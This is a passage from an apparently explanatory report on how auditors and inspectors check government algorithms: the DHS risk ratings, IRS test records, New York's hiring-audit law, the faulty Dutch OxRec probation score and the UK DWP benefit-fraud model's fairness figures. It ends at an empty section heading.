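Only about 22 of the 433 systems (5%) appeared in the government's public algorithm register. The 433 included 167 experiments and 141 systems that organisations had already stopped using, which may partly explain the low share. But around 144 systems were not mainly for internal work, and even if all 22 registered systems were among them, the register would cover only about 15% of that group.

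The Netherlands Court of Audit also found that organisations couldn't tell whether 35% of the AI systems they had in use met expectations, in some cases because nobody had set goals in advance. An organisation in this position has little basis for calling a system low risk, because it doesn't know how often the system is wrong.

In the United States, the safeguards required for a federal AI system depend heavily on the phrase "principal basis". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) calls a system high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies then have to test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it for harm and give people a way to appeal. OMB presumes that certain kinds of system are high-impact, but an agency can determine that a particular one isn't.

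DHS did this for ELITE, a tool that extracts addresses from criminal records, warrants and other documents to help ICE find people. DHS reasoned that officers review and validate each lead before they decide what to do. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) objects that people can't review a computer's output without being influenced by it. DHS also has surveillance towers on the border that alert agents when they detect what is probably a person. It calls these low-impact because the AI merely signals the presence of an object. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

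DHS has a reasonable point that human review can make a difference. If every program that influenced an official counted as high-impact, agencies might spend as much time testing a search engine as testing facial recognition. But an auditor could test whether officers actually correct ELITE's mistakes. If ELITE produces 1,000 addresses and officers reject ten, the leads may be excellent, or the officers may be approving addresses with little scrutiny. The auditor could check a random sample of the approved addresses against other evidence. If 15% were wrong, the officers' review would not be much of a safeguard. The towers would need a different test, because agents can reject a false alarm but can't review something the software failed to flag.

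An agency can also change a rating later. OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place for high-impact uses or end those uses. DHS, which has more than 50 of them, published an updated inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that CBP had lowered the rating of a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and had erased its earlier answers about risk management. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that "the file gets thinner" whenever DHS decides that a system is less risky than it first thought.

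ICE moved a tool that reads licence plates back to "pilot" status, again without explanation, and deleted its answers about safeguards, all of which were "in-progress". Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are small and short enough and meet other conditions. But DHS had reported the tool as operational since September 2025.

Not all the changes reduced transparency. DHS raised the rating of an airport screening tool and added details of how it manages the risks. It explained that it had lowered the rating of a visa database because staff use it as an advanced search function. It also published a clear account of a translation tool that ICE uses in immigration interviews, including the supplier and the risks, though the tool had already been in use for a year.

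Deleted answers and missing explanations make it harder to learn from systems after an agency stops using them. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, could only guess that it had not helped in the way ICE intended. If ICE kept the scores and recorded who absconded, an auditor could still measure the tool's accuracy and check whether it overestimated the risk for some groups.

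Some agencies have a check on self-classification. Under the IRS's AI policy, a central official can review and override a decision that a system is not high-impact. This official still works for the same agency, but can compare decisions across departments and ask for reasons. DHS has given its equivalent official more freedom to relax the rules. According to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), the chief AI officer may waive any requirement in the department's policy, including its bans on particular uses. A waiver is easier to scrutinise than a quiet change of rating, provided the officer must record the reason and an auditor can read it.

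### Missing test records at the US tax service

DHS published statements about safeguards without the results to support them. IRS staff said they had done the work, but they had often kept no record of it.

TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, examined how the agency checked the data behind its high-impact AI models. Managers and data scientists told TIGTA they had checked the quality of the data and whether it suited the purpose (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). Of the five cases TIGTA reviewed, one had documents describing the testing procedures and four had no testing documentation.

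Five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is across the IRS, and missing paperwork doesn't prove that the data or the checks were poor. But without records, nobody outside the team can tell whether the checks covered, for instance, people who file on paper or who have moved. The team may also struggle to repeat the checks on new data, especially if the person who ran them has left.

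IRS managers accepted that better documentation would probably improve their decisions about risk, but had not made it a priority. They agreed to standardise the checks and to document whether data is fit for its purpose, and said they had already done so.

TIGTA also looked at how the IRS manages AI risks more widely. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reports that the agency uses AI for hundreds of purposes and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. The IRS agreed to follow OMB's requirements and said it would finish impact assessments by November 2026 for the high-impact systems it was already using.

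Those assessments should fill a gap, but they could repeat the problem found at DHS if they contain only assurances. TIGTA could test for this by choosing a few assessments, asking for the data and code behind them, and repeating the checks. It may also need to consider who will do the work, because the GAO report that counted the IRS's 126 AI uses found that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled people to support or develop new AI tools.

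### New York's hiring law

New York City has tried to make private employers produce evidence about bias. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers certain automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity and compares each with the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths test. An employer that breaks the law may have to pay up to $1,500 per violation per day.

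In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published an audit of how New York City's consumer protection department had enforced the law during its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department relied mainly on complaints, but many never reached it. The auditors called the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, and staff sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place.

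The department had also reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's team reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. City staff had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The gap between the two reviews is strong evidence against treating a regulator's review as proof of quality.

Even the more careful review was limited, because a reader can see whether a published audit omits a required group or contains inconsistent figures, but generally can't tell whether the figures are right. If an employer's auditor reports that the tool selected 40% of men and 36% of women, the ratio of 0.9 looks fine. To check those rates, the city would need a list of applicants with their sex and the tool's decision on each one, and would need to know whether the list included everyone the tool had assessed.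 The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

Even a truthful audit may miss bias. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's early effects, notes that the required tests measure only disparate impact by race and gender. A tool could pass them while rejecting nearly every applicant over 55 or many disabled applicants.

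Employers also have considerable freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight can conclude that it needs no audit. An outsider can't check that conclusion without seeing how recruiters use the score. This resembles the argument over "principal basis" at DHS.

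The study's student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may have broken the law, decided that their tools fell outside it, or not used such tools at all. The researchers call this "null compliance" because a missing audit doesn't show which explanation is correct. If employers that use no covered tool had to publish a short statement saying so and explaining why, the city would at least have a claim to investigate.

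The city and state governments have similar gaps in the records of their own AI systems. In 2023, the Comptroller found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" in a sample of city agencies that included the police and the education department. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the Comptroller's recommendations. It had begun to assess the risks of AI tools and set up a citywide steering committee, but the assessments were voluntary, agencies decided for themselves which tools to report, and the city still had no complete inventory.

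The city responded that its latest annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. A longer list is progress, but nobody can say how complete it is without an independent count.

The state Comptroller examined four agencies for the period from January 2019 to November 2024. Government Technology reports that the auditors found safeguards had not kept pace with the use of AI. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State* reports that each agency had its own approach to oversight and that the auditors found major gaps in compliance, training and risk management.

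New laws require the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and set up a process for public complaints. The office was due by June 2026. By September, the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing further about its work.

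## How did errors in a Dutch probation algorithm go unnoticed for seven years?

In 2025, Dutch inspectors compared the program code of an algorithm called OxRec with the formula its developers had published and found that the two didn't match. Few of the auditors described above had attempted such a comparison.

The Dutch probation service had used OxRec since 2018 to estimate the risk that a suspect or offender would commit another crime. In its February 2026 report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), the country's justice and security inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) concluded that the service had never applied OxRec correctly.

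### From thirteen answers to a risk score

Researchers at the University of Oxford developed OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) in 2016, using the records of 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. They used Cox regression, a method that *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) traces to work in the 1970s on patients' chances of survival. People choose which characteristics to include, and the computer uses past cases to calculate a weight, called a coefficient, for each one.

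In the Dutch version, a probation officer enters thirteen details about a person:

- sex, age, marital status and years of education
- whether the person has a job, their income, and a score for their neighbourhood, which the software derives from the postcode
- how long they have spent in custody, whether the current offence was violent, and whether they have an earlier conviction for violence
- alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems

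The software adds up the coefficients that apply to a person. In the calculation for violent reoffending, for example, being a woman subtracts 1.364 from the total and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. A formula then converts the total into a probability. In a standard Cox model, the probability is 1 − S^exp(total), where S is the chance that someone with a total of zero does not reoffend in the period. OxRec has one formula for people who have been in custody and another for people who have not.

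The officer sees the chance of any new offence, and of a violent one, within one year and within two. The software also classes the risk as low, medium or high. For reoffending in general, a chance below 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium and anything above that is high. For violent reoffending, the cut-offs are 10% and 30%.

Before adopting OxRec, the probation service asked the developers to test it on data about 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. OxRec greatly overestimated their risk, so the developers scaled everyone's score down by the same factor but kept the Swedish coefficients. It also ranked people by risk less accurately than in Sweden. Given one person who reoffended and one who didn't, it gave the reoffender the higher score about 68% of the time, compared with 75% in Sweden and 50% for random guessing.

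### How the score reaches a court

Officers first gather information about matters such as housing, debts and addiction, and fill in OxRec last. The software shows them the score and immediately prompts them to enter their own final judgement. It also copies the score and category into the report that goes to the prosecutor or the court. Officers may disagree with the OxRec result, but they have to give reasons.

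Officials acknowledged in an internal note, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), that these reports can affect whether a suspect is held before trial or which sentence an offender receives. The inspectors found 97 published judgments that referred to OxRec. The total is probably higher, because the Netherlands publishes only some of its judgments. The judgments they found gave the risk category, but only a few also gave the percentage, so a score just above a cut-off could look like a clear difference in risk.

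OxRec's influence on officers' judgement is unclear. In 2023 and 2024, officers used it about 43,500 times a year, and their final judgement matched its category in 78% of cases, but they might often have reached the same conclusion without it. Some of the five officers the inspectors interviewed said OxRec counted as much as their own assessment and could settle doubtful cases. An earlier university study found that the score and criminal history influenced officers' judgement most, but that the score was not decisive. The inspectorate did not investigate how the errors affected advice or sentences.

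### Three faults in the software

In the most serious fault, the software swapped the formulas for people who had been in custody and people who had not. This made scores too low for people who had been in custody and too high for those who had not.

The software also treated anyone who had spent less than six months in custody as if they had spent none. Someone who had spent three months in custody was therefore put in the wrong group, but because the formulas were swapped, the software happened to apply the right one to that person.

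Correcting only the swap would make scores too low for people with short spells in custody, because the software would apply the wrong formula to them for the first time. In the government's response to parliament, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the state secretary wrote that the probation service had corrected the swap in autumn 2025 and made some other changes, but did not say whether these included a change to the six-month rule.

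The third fault was a wrong coefficient for drug misuse in the calculation for general reoffending. The software used 0.512, whereas the inspectors give the published value as 0.571. In a standard Cox model, drug misuse would then multiply the underlying rate of reoffending by 1.67 instead of 1.77. Someone whose score should have been 50% would get about 48%. This small difference could move a person close to a cut-off into a lower category.

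The inspectors used three records to establish that all three faults dated from 2018. The code showed what the software calculated, the functional design described what the programmers were supposed to build, and the version history let the inspectors see earlier versions. Without the version history, they might have been unable to tell whether the faults had affected seven years of scores or only those since the latest update. The inspectors did not explain how the formulas came to be swapped.

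### What the 21% means

To estimate the effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They scored each combination twice, once using the published method and once using the probation service's method.

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
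| Risk underestimated | 75% of combinations, by 4.9 percentage points on average | 58%, by 1 point |
| Risk overestimated | The rest, by 6.2 points on average | The rest, by 0.8 points |

Every score was wrong, but often by too little to change the risk category. A person scored at 42% instead of 46% is still correctly rated medium-risk, but someone scored at 48% instead of 53% is rated medium-risk when they should be rated high-risk. The errors were smaller for violent reoffending because its two formulas differ less.

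For general reoffending, about 21% of combinations ended up in the wrong category. The simulation counted each combination once, whether it described thousands of people or nobody, so the share of real people in the wrong category may be different.

It may also mislead readers about which error was more common. Three of the form's four custody lengths are six months or longer, so most of the combinations probably describe people with long spells in custody, whose scores the swap lowered. But the probation service also uses OxRec for suspects awaiting trial and for offenders who never went to prison. If they make up most of its cases, overestimates may have been more common in practice than underestimates.

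Besides the three software faults, the 21% also covers the effect of two inputs that the original OxRec had and the Dutch version lacks: migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch version gives everybody 30.75% of the coefficient for migration background, because that was the share of the Swedish prisoners who had one. It treats everyone as free of severe mental illness, because the Dutch test data had no information about it. Officers have no way to enter psychosis, so people who have it get scores that are too low.

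The simulation counted both omissions as errors, so repairing all three software faults would not bring the 21% down to zero. Counting the omission of migration background as an error is questionable, because the probation service left it out to avoid treating people differently by ethnicity, in breach of the Dutch constitution. The inspectors objected to how the service dropped the two inputs. The coefficients depend on one another, so the developers should have recalculated all of them without those inputs. Both the summary of the inspectors' report and the state secretary's letter link the 21% to the software faults alone, but the report's annex shows that the calculation included the omissions.

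The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), states that the risk was wrong in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". The full report does not contain that figure, which may be 21% rounded up. The word "recommendations" is also misleading, because the inspectors did not recalculate any real recommendations.

The probation service may be able to produce a better estimate. The inspectorate notes that the service could have used the data it had collected since 2018 to retrain OxRec. If it still has the officers' answers, it could run them through corrected software and count how many people change category. The state secretary argued that nobody can establish whether officers would have given different advice, because human judgement can't be reconstructed afterwards. This is a reasonable point about the advice, but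 the scores are arithmetic and can be recalculated from the same answers.

### Why nobody caught the faults

In July 2020, the member of parliament Van Nispen asked how much insight the probation service had into OxRec's source code. Minister Dekker replied that the service understood the algorithm because its developers had worked openly and published their articles for anyone to read (Van Nispen and Dekker, *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming*, 2020). The articles explained which risk factors and statistical models the developers had chosen. But they described what OxRec was meant to calculate, and by 2020 the service's software had been calculating something else for two years.

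The developers' test on Dutch data could not reveal this either. They ran it before the service started using OxRec, so it covered the published method and not the software that officers would use.

Officers had little chance of noticing the errors. A score of 36% looks as plausible as 41%, and officers often don't find out whether the person reoffends. The software did not show them how much each answer had contributed to the score. They also heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was no more reliable than tossing a coin, which was unlikely to encourage them to question a surprising score. By contrast, the service's three tools for assessing male sex offenders show the points for each answer, so officers can check the addition. The inspectors found no faults in how the software calculated those scores, although it did not combine them as the manuals require.

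The errors went unnoticed partly because none of the three organisations that make up the probation service had a person or committee responsible for OxRec's use and upkeep. Knowledge of the algorithm was scattered among them, and there were too few software tests to catch the faults.

| Status | Records |
|---|---|
| Existed | Published formula and coefficients; Dutch test results; code, version history and functional design |
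| Missing | A data protection impact assessment covering the algorithms; a policy for regular validation; a human rights assessment; an entry in the public algorithm register |
| Never compared | The published formula with the code; scores since 2018 with actual reoffending |

Most of the missing documents would probably not have exposed the software faults. EU privacy law requires a data protection impact assessment for this kind of profiling. The service had written one for its advisory work as a whole, but it didn't mention the algorithms. An assessment that covered them might have led someone to ask who was checking OxRec, but its writers could easily have described the published method without checking the code. The same is true of an entry in the register. A policy for regular validation would have been more useful, if it covered the software as well as the formula.

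Each fault needed a different check.

| Fault | Check that could have caught it | Check that could have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped formulas | Calculate scores by hand for one person who has been in custody for a year and one who has not, then compare them with the software's | Comparing average predicted and actual reoffending for everyone together |
| Short spells in custody counted as none | Read the code against the definition of custody | Comparing final scores, because the swap hid the fault |
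| Wrong drug coefficient | Compare every coefficient in the code with the published one | Testing only people who do not misuse drugs |

The swap could have gone unnoticed in an overall average because it raised some scores and lowered others. Across all the combinations in the simulation, the errors for general reoffending nearly cancelled out, leaving an average underestimate of about two points. Separate results for people who had and had not been in custody would have made the problem much easier to see.

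Repairs need checking too, and the inspectors recommended that the service verify the software again after every change.

Some of OxRec's weaknesses were already public. A table published with the Dutch test shows that eleven of the thirteen inputs were defined differently than in the Swedish data. In Sweden, for instance, employment meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch version also counts volunteering and caring for one's children. The developers warned that such differences might have contributed to the weaker results. Even so, the service did not have the coefficients recalculated on Dutch data.

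### Neighbourhood and income

Even if the software had followed the published method exactly, OxRec would still have used neighbourhood and income to judge people. Some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background, so a neighbourhood score can act as a proxy for ethnicity. Law professor Gijs van Dijck warned of this in a Dutch law journal in 2020.

The probation service replied that OxRec had no question about ethnicity. Minister Dekker argued that the neighbourhood score reflected a person's socio-economic status, and that research had shown it made the predictions more reliable. Neither explained why the score couldn't also be a proxy for ethnicity. The service also said that the score changed the estimated probability by only 0 to 2% on average. An input with so small an effect is unlikely to improve the predictions much, which weakens the case for using it.

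The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers neighbourhood and income likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its guidelines, an organisation may use them only if, among other conditions, they substantially improve the predictions, no reasonable alternative exists and the benefits outweigh the harm. It must also monitor the algorithm's quality continuously. The inspectorate found that the probation service had not met these conditions and concluded that its use of OxRec was prohibited.

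The inspectors did not measure whether OxRec treated people with a migration background worse. The probation service had not measured this after Van Dijck's warning either, nor had it tested how well OxRec worked without neighbourhood and income. Researchers would need to compare scores with actual reoffending for each origin group, with and without those two inputs. The service does not ask for people's origin, but the national statistics office might be able to supply totals for each group, as it did for the student grant checks.

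The government has not promised to remove the two inputs. In another parliamentary exchange, Coenradie and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), the state secretary said that inputs would be removed only if they led to unjustified distinctions between people, and agreed that ignoring factors linked to reoffending could make the estimates less realistic. The state secretary also said there were no known cases of people who had demonstrably received unfairly heavy punishments because of the algorithms, but this offers little reassurance because nobody has examined how the scores affected sentences.

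### The pause

The inspectors told the probation service's directors about their first findings in July 2025, but the service did not stop using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have used it about 25,000 times in between, and the formulas were still swapped for part of that period. In Struijs and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), the state secretary said, when asked about the delay, that the service needed time to agree new ways of working without lowering the quality of its advice.

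Suddenly stopping use of the algorithm would have affected thousands of cases, and the inspectors acknowledged that they had not studied the consequences of doing so. But the service could have warned prosecutors and judges about the faults while it prepared the pause. In its letter, the government says that the service coordinated the pause with them, but not when the service first told them that the scores were wrong.

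During the pause, officers still assess the risk of reoffending, for example with a colleague reviewing their work. The service plans to resume using OxRec after it has checked all of the software and made the necessary improvements. It has commissioned the data protection impact assessment that was missing. It disputed the inspectors' view that OxRec is an AI system and is now looking into whether the AI Act applies. It will also write a protocol for evaluating its risk assessment tools and a document justifying each one.

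The state secretary expected to update parliament in autumn 2026. News coverage up to early December does not appear to mention an update, and it is unclear whether OxRec is back in use.

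## What do the UK's published records on its benefit fraud model show and withhold?

Unlike the Dutch inspectors, who could read OxRec's code, the British public cannot read the code of the model that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses to look for fraud in Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people on low incomes. Until July 2025, the public also had almost no figures on the model.

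People who claim Universal Credit can ask for a repayable advance to cover their bills until the first payment. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that fraudsters exploited the online application service. In its first 18 months, the service received about 100,000 suspected false claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million. DWP responded with several controls, including a machine-learning model, which it has used since May 2022, according to the UK's National Audit Office.

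According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, DWP trained the model on past claims and fraud referrals. The model estimates how likely a request is to be fraudulent, and an employee then approves or declines the riskiest requests.

### From refusal to publication

In an early answer to Parliament, DWP said it had no plans to publish the results of its trials because fraudsters could use them (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*). In December 2024, it also refused to release the equality impact assessment it had carried out before introducing the model, saying that publication would make the model less effective against fraud (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2024).

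The first substantial evidence of disparities came from an 11-page internal analysis from February 2024, which the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained through a freedom of information request. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, DWP had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in how often the model referred people and in how often the referrals proved correct. DWP concluded that there were no immediate concerns of unfair treatment, partly because an employee always made the decision. It reached the same conclusion about race, sex, sexual orientation and religion, which it had not tested.

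In early 2024, DWP told an MP that its checks for bias had "not identified any areas of concern", according to Parallel Parliament. That answer may be consistent with the internal analysis if DWP did not regard the disparities as a concern. But the MP could not have learned from it that the department was finding disparities.

DWP blacked out parts of the analysis, so readers couldn't tell which age groups fared worse or whether the model was more or less likely to wrongly single out disabled people. Public Law Project's *dwp needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* later described the system as having discriminated against people with disabilities. The figures DWP published in 2025 show that the model was much less likely to refer people who reported an illness than other people. Those figures cover a different period, and illness is not the same as disability, but the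 redactions made it hard for anyone to discuss the problem accurately.

In early 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. The Stack's *dont worry about machine learning bias dwp tells concerned mps* reports that the committee asked for the latest fairness results "in confidence if necessary". DWP went further and published an assessment that July.

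### The 2025 figures

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests for advances from April 2024 to March 2025. It gives only ratios, which compare groups by how often the model referred their requests and how often those referrals were correct, meaning that an employee then refused to pay.

| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Precision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
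| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model was 2.8 times as likely to refer someone aged 55 to 65 as someone aged 35 to 44, but its precision for the older group was 0.58 times its precision for the younger group. The extreme figure for people aged 66 and over deserves caution, because they made up 0.1% of the data and can claim Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances.

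DWP reads the two ratios together. If the model refers a group more often and those referrals are also correct more often, DWP takes this as a sign that the model is finding real fraud. DWP was satisfied with the results for people under 35, couples and people who reported an illness. For people over 44, it admitted that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect". It promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality, but kept using it because it judged the concerns about discrimination minimal.

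The figures give some support to DWP's view that the model finds real fraud in the groups it refers more often. Multiplying the two ratios shows that correct referrals per applicant were about 2.2 times as high for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, and 1.6 times as high for people aged 55 to 65 as for those aged 35 to 44. Different rates of fraud may explain part of the disparity.

However, a refusal does not prove fraud. If staff were stricter about foreign documents, or an older applicant couldn't find the right evidence, the resulting refusal would make the model look more accurate. DWP also sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, so it could check whether staff refuse some groups more often within that sample. The assessment does not report such a comparison.

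### Why DWP tested only one protected characteristic

The Equality Act 2010 lists nine protected characteristics: age, sex, race, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. DWP can work out everyone's age from their date of birth. For the others, it relies largely on an optional questionnaire, and it analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people give an answer other than "prefer not to say". Responses from the people the model rated high-risk did not reach that threshold.

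The threshold guards against a real problem, because missing answers make an ethnic group's share of referrals uncertain. Suppose the model refers 1,000 people, 600 of them state their ethnicity, and 60 of those are Black. The Black share of everyone referred could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 400 people is Black, to 46%, if all of them are. But a 70% response rate still leaves a wide range. If 700 people answered and 70 were Black, the share could be between 7% and 37%. DWP could publish such ranges along with the response rates, so that readers would at least know how uncertain the figures were.

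DWP treats nationality, couple status and reported illness as unprotected characteristics and warns against using them as substitutes for protected ones. This is reasonable for couples, who may not be married, and for illnesses that don't amount to a disability. It is surprising for nationality, because section 9 of the Equality Act includes nationality in its definition of race, and DWP itself had counted nationality as protected in the 2024 analysis.

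Trendall reports that Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". That is too pessimistic if DWP can obtain data on the missing characteristics elsewhere. The Dutch statistics office supplied totals by origin for the student grant checks, and American researchers estimated taxpayers' race from names and neighbourhoods. However, DWP says it could not identify any direct proxies for the missing characteristics. False details on fraudulent requests would also make such analysis harder in the UK.

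### What the ratios leave out

The ratios don't show how many people the model wrongly refers. To compare wrong referrals between two groups, a reader also needs the precision for one of them. If r is the referral ratio, k is the precision ratio and p is the precision for the comparison group, then:

Ratio of wrong referrals per applicant = r(1 − kp)/(1 − p)

For example, suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 applicants aged 35 to 44, and half of those referrals are correct. It would then refer 280 of every 10,000 applicants aged 55 to 65, and 29% of those referrals (0.58 × 50%) would be correct. Per 10,000 applicants, that is 50 wrong referrals in the younger group and about 199 in the older group, so an older applicant would be about four times as likely to be wrongly referred.

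DWP did not publish p in the assessment. The table shows what the ratio of wrong referrals would be for three possible values of p, which may differ between rows because the comparison groups differ.

| Group | p = 10% | p = 25% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Couples | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

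The missing figure hardly affects the result for non-UK nationals but matters a great deal for couples. DWP called the result for couples a good outcome because both of their ratios were below 1. But if more than about 21% of referrals of single claimants were correct, the model wrongly referred couples more often than single people.

The ratios put upper limits on some of the underlying rates, because no rate can exceed 100%. Precision for people aged 25 to 34 was 1.22 times that for people aged 35 to 44, so precision for the 35 to 44 group can't have been above 82%. Precision for people aged 55 to 65 was then at most 48%, which means that staff approved more than half of the requests the model referred from this group. The ratio of 49.24 for the oldest group means that the model referred at most about 2% of applicants aged 35 to 44, and at most about 6% of those aged 55 to 65.

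DWP also says that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a control sample, which combines random high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that meant half of each, the model could be at most twice as effective, not 2.9 times, because the fraud rate in the sample would be at least half the rate among high-risk requests, even if every low-risk request were honest. DWP may instead have drawn the same fraction of high-risk requests as of low-risk ones, which would make the sample resemble requests as a whole. Precision would then be 2.9 times the share of all requests that staff would refuse.

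DWP's estimates of fraud and error allow a rough guess at p. They put the total at between nothing and £60 million of the £0.8 billion it advanced in 2024–25, or up to 7.5%. If staff would refuse a similar share of requests, precision would be at most about 22%, and roughly four in five referrals would be wrong. The true figure could be quite different, because the estimate measures pounds rather than requests and covers money that had already passed the controls.

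Later documents supplied only some of the missing information. Schofield, DWP's most senior official, said in a letter to the committee (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025) that staff had refused around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years. He did not say how many requests the model had referred. Its overall precision, the share of referred requests that staff refused, would be 50% if it had referred 14,000 and 10% if it had referred 70,000.

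### The department's case for the model

DWP argues that the alternatives would be worse for honest claimants. Before it introduced the model and other data-driven controls, everyone who wanted an advance had to attend a face-to-face appointment. DWP could ask everyone for full evidence again, but this would delay many people who urgently need money. A model that refers a small share of requests lets most applicants avoid that delay.

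An employee reviews every request the model refers. DWP does not show the employee a risk score or reveal that the model chose the request, and it mixes in requests from the control sample. This is a much better design than OxRec's, which showed probation officers a score just before asking for their own judgement. It should make staff less likely to defer to the model, although they may still assume any request they receive is suspicious.

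Human review can't undo the referral. The NAO describes people over 44 and non-UK nationals as "over referred" and says they are more likely to have to find and provide extra evidence. DWP says the median delay for high-risk requests that staff approve is one day, compared with same-day payment for requests not flagged by any fraud control. The median doesn't show how long the longest delays are, and it excludes honest people whose requests staff wrongly refuse. They can apply again, and a refusal doesn't automatically end their Universal Credit claim.

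The benefits of the model look smaller than DWP's assessment suggested. In July 2025, DWP said the model had helped to more than halve the estimated scale of the fraud. Schofield later disclosed that it had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, or at most about £700 per refused request, and said the wider set of controls had prevented far more fraud. DWP did not tell Trendall's sister publication whether the savings had exceeded the model's cost. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project questioned whether the tool was proportionate given the small savings.

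### Seventeen withheld fields

In December 2025, DWP added the model to the public register of government algorithms. The register follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a government template with questions about an algorithm's purpose, owner, data, human oversight and risks. The entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, has 17 fields that contain only a note that DWP withheld the answer under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers information whose release could hamper the prevention or detection of crime.

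| Subject | Withheld fields | What readers can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Frequency and scale | How many people the model scores and refers |
| Model | System architecture; model name, version and architecture | What kind of model it is, and whether it has changed since the 2025 assessment |
| Development data | Purposes, description, type, quantity, completeness and representativeness, cleaning, collection, storage and access, sharing agreements | Whether some groups were scarce in the data or DWP removed their records |
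| Data in daily use | Processing, storage and access, sharing agreements | How DWP prepares and protects applicants' data |

According to the entry, DWP retrains the model if performance falls significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. The entry doesn't record whether DWP had done so after the July assessment. With the model version also missing, a reader in 2026 couldn't tell whether the published ratios still described the model in use.

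Several of the completed fields also reveal little. Under "risks and mitigations", DWP repeats its conclusion that concerns are minimal without naming any risks. Under "model output", it describes how it mixes high-risk and control cases for staff to review. It marks required training as not applicable, although the employees who review referrals are its main safeguard.

The entry discloses that the model's target comes from the outcomes of earlier advances. This could create a feedback loop, in which past refusals shape future referrals. The random low-risk cases could help DWP detect and limit such a loop if it uses them for training or testing. Outsiders can't tell whether it does, because the details of the development data are withheld.

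### Gaming and confidential inspection

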